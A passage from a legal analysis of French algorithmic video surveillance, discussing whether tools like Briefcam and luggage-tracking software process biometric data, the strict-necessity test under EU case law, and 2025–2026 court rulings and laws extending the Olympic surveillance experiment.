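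Detecting a fall raises a milder version of the same problem. FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec describe the event in the decree as a person on the ground *after falling*, so the software may have to connect someone upright with someone lying down a second later. It can usually do this from position alone.

The answer therefore depends on how a particular program works and cannot be settled from the list of events. The Conseil constitutionnel required that the events be detectable without biometric data, and all eight seem to be. But paragraph IV also requires that each program actually work without such data, so each one has to be checked.

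### Who checks the software

Most of the checking relies on documents. The interior ministry must certify the software unless the State developed it or had it developed. The CNIL summary links this certificate to the requirements in paragraph VI of Article 10, which FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec describe as including representative training data and a system for correcting bias. The ban on biometric data is in paragraph IV, so it is not clear that the certificate covers it. Operators must also send the CNIL a commitment that they comply, and an assessment of any features that the ministry's general impact assessment leaves out. That second assessment should cover any feature that stores people's appearance, if the operator knows about the feature and describes it.

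People can also challenge a prefect's authorisation in court, including through urgent proceedings, and the Conseil constitutionnel counted this among the safeguards. This safeguard works only if they learn of the authorisation in time. During the Paris Games, the police prefect signed an order on 25 July 2024 authorising surveillance from 26 July to 11 August, but did not publish it until 30 July. La Quadrature complained to the CNIL, which reminded the interior ministry of its duty to publish such orders and closed the case. FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec report that some other orders were published only after the surveillance had ended.

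The CNIL has not changed its terminology since. In December 2024, reporting on its inspections of the interior ministry and several towns, the CNIL (2024) described augmented cameras as analysing people in real time to deduce information about them. In a July 2025 statement, it used the same term for cameras that estimate the age of customers in tobacco shops, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *"Augmented" cameras in tobacco shops* (2025). Apparent age is a physical characteristic, but the shop can estimate it without recognising the customer, as in the EDPB's example of the shopkeeper who adapts advertisements.

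## Briefcam, luggage tracking and Nice: what the classification would change

La Quadrature's argument is most convincing for re-identification, because the software has to recognise one particular person. French police have done this for years with Briefcam, a program that searches recorded footage. The national police acquired it in 2015 and the gendarmerie in 2017, and more than 200 towns use it, according to a letter La Quadrature sent to deputies in November 2024. After the investigative site Disclose reported in November 2023 that police had used the program's facial recognition function, the interior minister asked three inspectorates for a report.

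### A T-shirt and a suitcase

The inspectors' February 2024 report, which the letter quotes, describes a violent assault by someone on a scooter. The cameras were too far away and the footage too poor to show who the attacker was, but investigators noticed a two-coloured T-shirt with an unusual design. Over the next few days they obtained hundreds of hours of the town's footage by judicial order and loaded it into Briefcam. The program's "appearance similarity" function picked out someone in an identical T-shirt, filmed almost ten days after the assault. Investigators made enquiries in that area, then identified and arrested the attacker. The inspectors thought the arrest would have been impossible without the function.

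La Quadrature du Net uses the case to show that a garment can be enough to recognise, single out and arrest someone. The purpose test is hard for the group to meet with event detection, but it is no obstacle here because the police were looking for one particular person. The example is weaker on the requirement that the data relate to physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. If the attacker had lent the T-shirt to a friend, Briefcam would presumably have picked out the friend. The function may also compare build or height, which would help the group's argument considerably, but in this investigation it seems to have relied mainly on the T-shirt.

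The letter also quotes Robin Médard Inghilterra, a law lecturer at Université Paris 1, who considers Briefcam biometric. He notes that the Olympic Games Act excludes biometric data only from its own experiment, which leaves open how to classify software that towns bought independently. Briefcam lets an operator filter people by class (man, woman or child), bag, hat, type of clothing, colour and size, and search several cameras for someone of similar appearance. In his view, applying these filters uniquely identifies a person because it singles them out within an environment.

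That seems right for the similarity search, at least if it compares bodies as well as clothes. It is less convincing for the filters, which return everyone who matches. The EDPB would probably treat them as classification, unless an operator was using them to find a particular person.

Prevent PCP may be a better example for the group, although its aim sounds more harmless. This European project tested software in Paris and Marseille to detect abandoned luggage, and SNCF and RATP used it. La Quadrature, which complained to the CNIL, says the software detects the moment when a bag and a person separate, then retraces the owner's route through the station to check whether they come back.

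If this description is correct, the software does almost exactly what the EDPB describes in its shopping-centre example. It cannot match a traveller across cameras by position alone, so it needs some information about their appearance. It also has to analyse other travellers, because it can only recognise the owner by comparing the owner with the people nearby. La Quadrature is right that the term "luggage tracking" obscures this. But the description comes from the complainant, and the legal answer depends on whether the software compares bodies or only clothes. The CNIL was investigating the complaint in November 2024, and no outcome seems to be public.

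### Courts have used other grounds

Since 2024, French courts have ruled against several uses of algorithmic video surveillance, apparently without ever deciding whether the data were biometric.

In June 2024 the Conseil d'État heard an urgent case about Veesion, a company whose software searches supermarket footage for suspicious behaviour. According to FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec, the court held that supermarket cameras fall outside Article 10 of the Olympic Games Act, so shops could not rely on that article to analyse their footage.

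In January 2025 the Grenoble administrative court found a small town's use of Briefcam unlawful. FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec, one of whom represented La Quadrature in the case, report that the court found the use disproportionate and without a clear purpose. They mention no biometric finding, and they would be very unlikely to omit one because they argue that such software is biometric.

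The Nice case shows most clearly that a system can be illegal without processing biometric data. The city wanted software to monitor school entrances during opening hours, detect illegally parked vehicles and alert the municipal police. The CNIL inspected the city in April 2023, and in November 2024 it formally required the city to submit an impact assessment and request an opinion. The opinion, issued in May 2025, was that current law did not permit the system. The city challenged the opinion and lost on 30 January 2026.

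In *Municipality of Nice* (2026), the Conseil d'État explained that French law allows street cameras but does not allow systematic, automated analysis of their footage without an express provision. No other provision authorised the analysis either. The city's argument that its system was not high-risk under the AI Act made no difference.

The judges had no reason to mention biometric data, and did not, because the software analysed parked cars. Their ruling therefore applies to software that never analyses people, which La Quadrature's argument does not cover. But Parliament can overcome the ruling more easily, by passing a law that supplies the missing legal basis, as it did for the Olympic Games.

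The ruling probably does not affect police searches of recordings. An Assemblée nationale committee report on a bill about shops notes that investigators may already run automatic analysis on stored footage in a criminal investigation, in response to a judicial request. On that view, the police in the T-shirt case had a legal basis, so anyone challenging such a search needs another argument, which classifying the analysis as biometric would provide.

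### What strict necessity would require

The French Parliament cannot waive the EU rules on sensitive data, because EU law takes precedence over French statutes and French courts can refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with it. If a police system processes biometric data to identify people uniquely, the processing must therefore be strictly necessary, even if a French law authorises it.

The leading judgment is C-205/21, a Bulgarian case from January 2023 about police collection of biometric and genetic data. The Court of Justice held that strict necessity covers only a limited number of cases and that authorities must assess it particularly rigorously. They must consider how important the aim is and whether less intrusive means would achieve it just as effectively. They must also make sure that data outside the sensitive categories would not be enough.

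The Court's own test is whether an alternative would reasonably work as well. La Quadrature du Net also cites a stricter test from the European Commission's written observations in the case, under which it must be "totally impossible" to achieve the aim in another way.

Even the Court's test would be hard to meet for abandoned luggage. If timing how long a bag stands unattended works about as well, an operator cannot justify storing travellers' build and gait. The more convincingly the government argues that software can detect all eight events in the 2023 decree without biometric data, the harder it becomes to claim that any system strictly needs such data.

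The Court went further on 19 March 2026 in Comdribus (C-371/24), a case about French rules on taking biometric data from criminal suspects. According to FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec, the judgment means that national law may not provide for systematic collection from everyone reasonably suspected of an offence. The law must define specific purposes for collection, and the authority must assess whether it is strictly necessary in each case and give sufficient reasons.

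A live camera system probably could not comply with this, because the software analyses everyone who walks through a station and no officer can assess each of them beforehand. The government could reply that Comdribus is about taking data from identified suspects, and that for cameras it is enough to assess each deployment. A court might accept this, but it would be strange if the police had to justify fingerprinting one suspect more carefully than analysing the bodies of thousands of people they don't suspect of anything.

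A search in Briefcam fits the case law better. An investigator can record what the offence was, which other leads have failed, and why the search covers particular cameras and days. In the T-shirt case the police could have made a respectable argument for strict necessity, since the assault was violent and the original footage showed no usable face. The main difficulty would be the hundreds of hours of footage of other people. So Briefcam searches, the use most plausibly classified as biometric, may also be the use most likely to meet the strict necessity test.

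French courts may apply the strict necessity test more loosely than the Court of Justice does. In April 2022 the Conseil d'État approved facial recognition on the TAJ, a police database with photographs of several million people. It reasoned that officers could not compare so many faces by hand, or as reliably as an algorithm. FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec object that an authority could then make almost any processing strictly necessary by collecting more data. A city like Marseille, which had more cameras than its operators could watch, could use the court's reasoning too.

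They also criticise a 2021 decision on GendNotes, an app in which gendarmes record notes in the field. La Quadrature had argued that paper notebooks were already sufficient. The rapporteur public, who gives the court an independent legal opinion, replied that by this reasoning no automated processing would ever be necessary. The reply is partly convincing, because a notebook cannot send its contents to a database and so may not be as effective. But the court also accepted that police would record sensitive data only when strictly necessary because the law required it, which is a weak safeguard.

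Both decisions came before C-205/21, so they may be a poor guide to how the Conseil d'État would rule now. But one of the rulings that the two authors cite as confusing necessity with usefulness dates from December 2023, almost a year after C-205/21.

Shops and other private operators would face a different test because the GDPR governs their processing. A shop can usually justify ordinary cameras by its legitimate interest in preventing theft, but Article 9 has no such exception for sensitive data. Explicit consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if customers must agree before buying food. The most realistic option is a law based on substantial public interest, with proportionate rules and suitable safeguards. Parliament would then have to show that stopping shoplifting is important enough to justify biometric analysis of every customer.

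### Laws that authorise only non-biometric software

So far, parliament has avoided the question of strict necessity by authorising only software that does not process biometric data. That authorisation, for the Olympic experiment, was due to end in March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it in a transport security law, but the Conseil constitutionnel struck out the extension in April 2025 for a procedural reason. The law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Games then extended the experiment to 31 December 2027.

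That date is no longer current, because Article 50 of the RIPOST law extends the experiment to 2030, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The government introduced the law as a security bill, Senate no. 472, also in March 2026, and the Senate adopted the final text on 21 July. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports that the Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of it on 14 August.

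The law also expands where the software can run. In the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026), the text adopted in July, the aim is still to prevent terrorism and serious threats to people's safety. Besides sports, recreational and cultural events and their surroundings, the software may also cover other at-risk events, as well as buildings and places open to the public that the interior minister puts on a list. The government's examples, in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N°907* (2026), are an international summit and a tourist site.

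La Quadrature warns that three-month authorisations, renewable for as long as the threat lasts, could make the surveillance almost permanent. The July text goes further, allowing an authorisation to last as long as the permit for the cameras where the risk is permanent. The three-month limit applies to sites at risk because of exceptional circumstances.

The government says the wider scope will let it test the technology in more varied and more frequent situations. This is a sensible reason for an experiment, but it would be a poor argument for strict necessity, because an authority still finding out whether software works can hardly show that nothing less intrusive would work as well. La Quadrature du Net notes that the committee evaluating the Olympic experiment had already criticised the technology's effectiveness and usefulness.

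The July text keeps the ban on biometric data in paragraph IV of the Olympic Games Act. If a court decided that one of the authorised programs processed such data, the Act would not cover that program. Its operator would have no legal basis, much like Nice, and the court would not have to consider strict necessity. The operator could switch off the function that processed the data or buy different software. Parliament could also repeal the ban, but the new law would have to meet the EU conditions for sensitive data.

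In its November 2024 letter, La Quadrature du Net made a related point about a transport security bill that would have let SNCF and RATP security staff use "non-biometric" software to extract footage requested by investigators. The group called this a flagrant contradiction because it believed the bill was really meant to legalise tools like Briefcam. The wording contradicts itself only if such software cannot work without biometric data. A program that finds footage by time, place or type of vehicle could comply. The bill would not have authorised a tool that finds people by their bodies, because calling it "non-biometric" would not change what it does.

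The proposals for shops take the same approach. The Assemblée nationale passed a bill that would allow algorithmic analysis in shops particularly exposed to theft until 31 December 2027, and sent it to the Sénat. In committee, the deputy Paul Midy (2026), in *Amendement N° CL27*, had added safeguards modelled on the Olympic scheme, including a decree listing the events to detect, an impact assessment and authorisation by the prefect. Midy also tried to add the shops scheme to the RIPOST law through another amendment. Its text, on the Assemblée nationale's site, prohibited biometric identification and the processing of any biometric data. The joint committee of the two chambers dropped this amendment, and in September 2026 La Quadrature du Net described the separate bill as stalled.

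It is unclear how such a clause would apply to software like Veesion's. The software analyses customers' movements, which are behavioural characteristics, but it does not need to recognise a person to detect that they have put a bottle in their coat. If it also followed customers from aisle to aisle by build or gait, the ban on biometric data could exclude it.

Another bill, filed in the Senate on 12 May 2026, would make algorithmic video surveillance generally available. According to the Sénat, it reuses the provisions adopted for the 2024 Games, presumably including the ban on biometric data. The Assemblée nationale's *Étapes de lecture* (2026) lists no stage after the bill's referral to committee.

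### Why it would not be a ban

In its dossier, La Quadrature du Net (2023) argued that nobody could demonstrate strict necessity for the Olympic Games, and also called for a ban. It had good reason to do both, because an authority can sometimes demonstrate strict necessity. The Conseil d'État has already found that facial recognition on millions of police photographs meets this condition. A court would also have to assess each system separately, and might reject permanent tracking across a railway station but allow investigators to search for one violent suspect. Software that only counts people or detects fires would remain outside the rules on biometric data.

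If La Quadrature du Net wins the argument, parliament could even respond by authorising biometric surveillance openly. Toulouse's municipal police tested software from one supplier, Orasio, until early 2026. *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026) quotes its co-founder, Florian Fournier, who in May 2025 raised the possibility of a law allowing live searches in terrorism or other extreme cases. He said Orasio already had the technology to use a photograph of someone to detect them passing a street camera.
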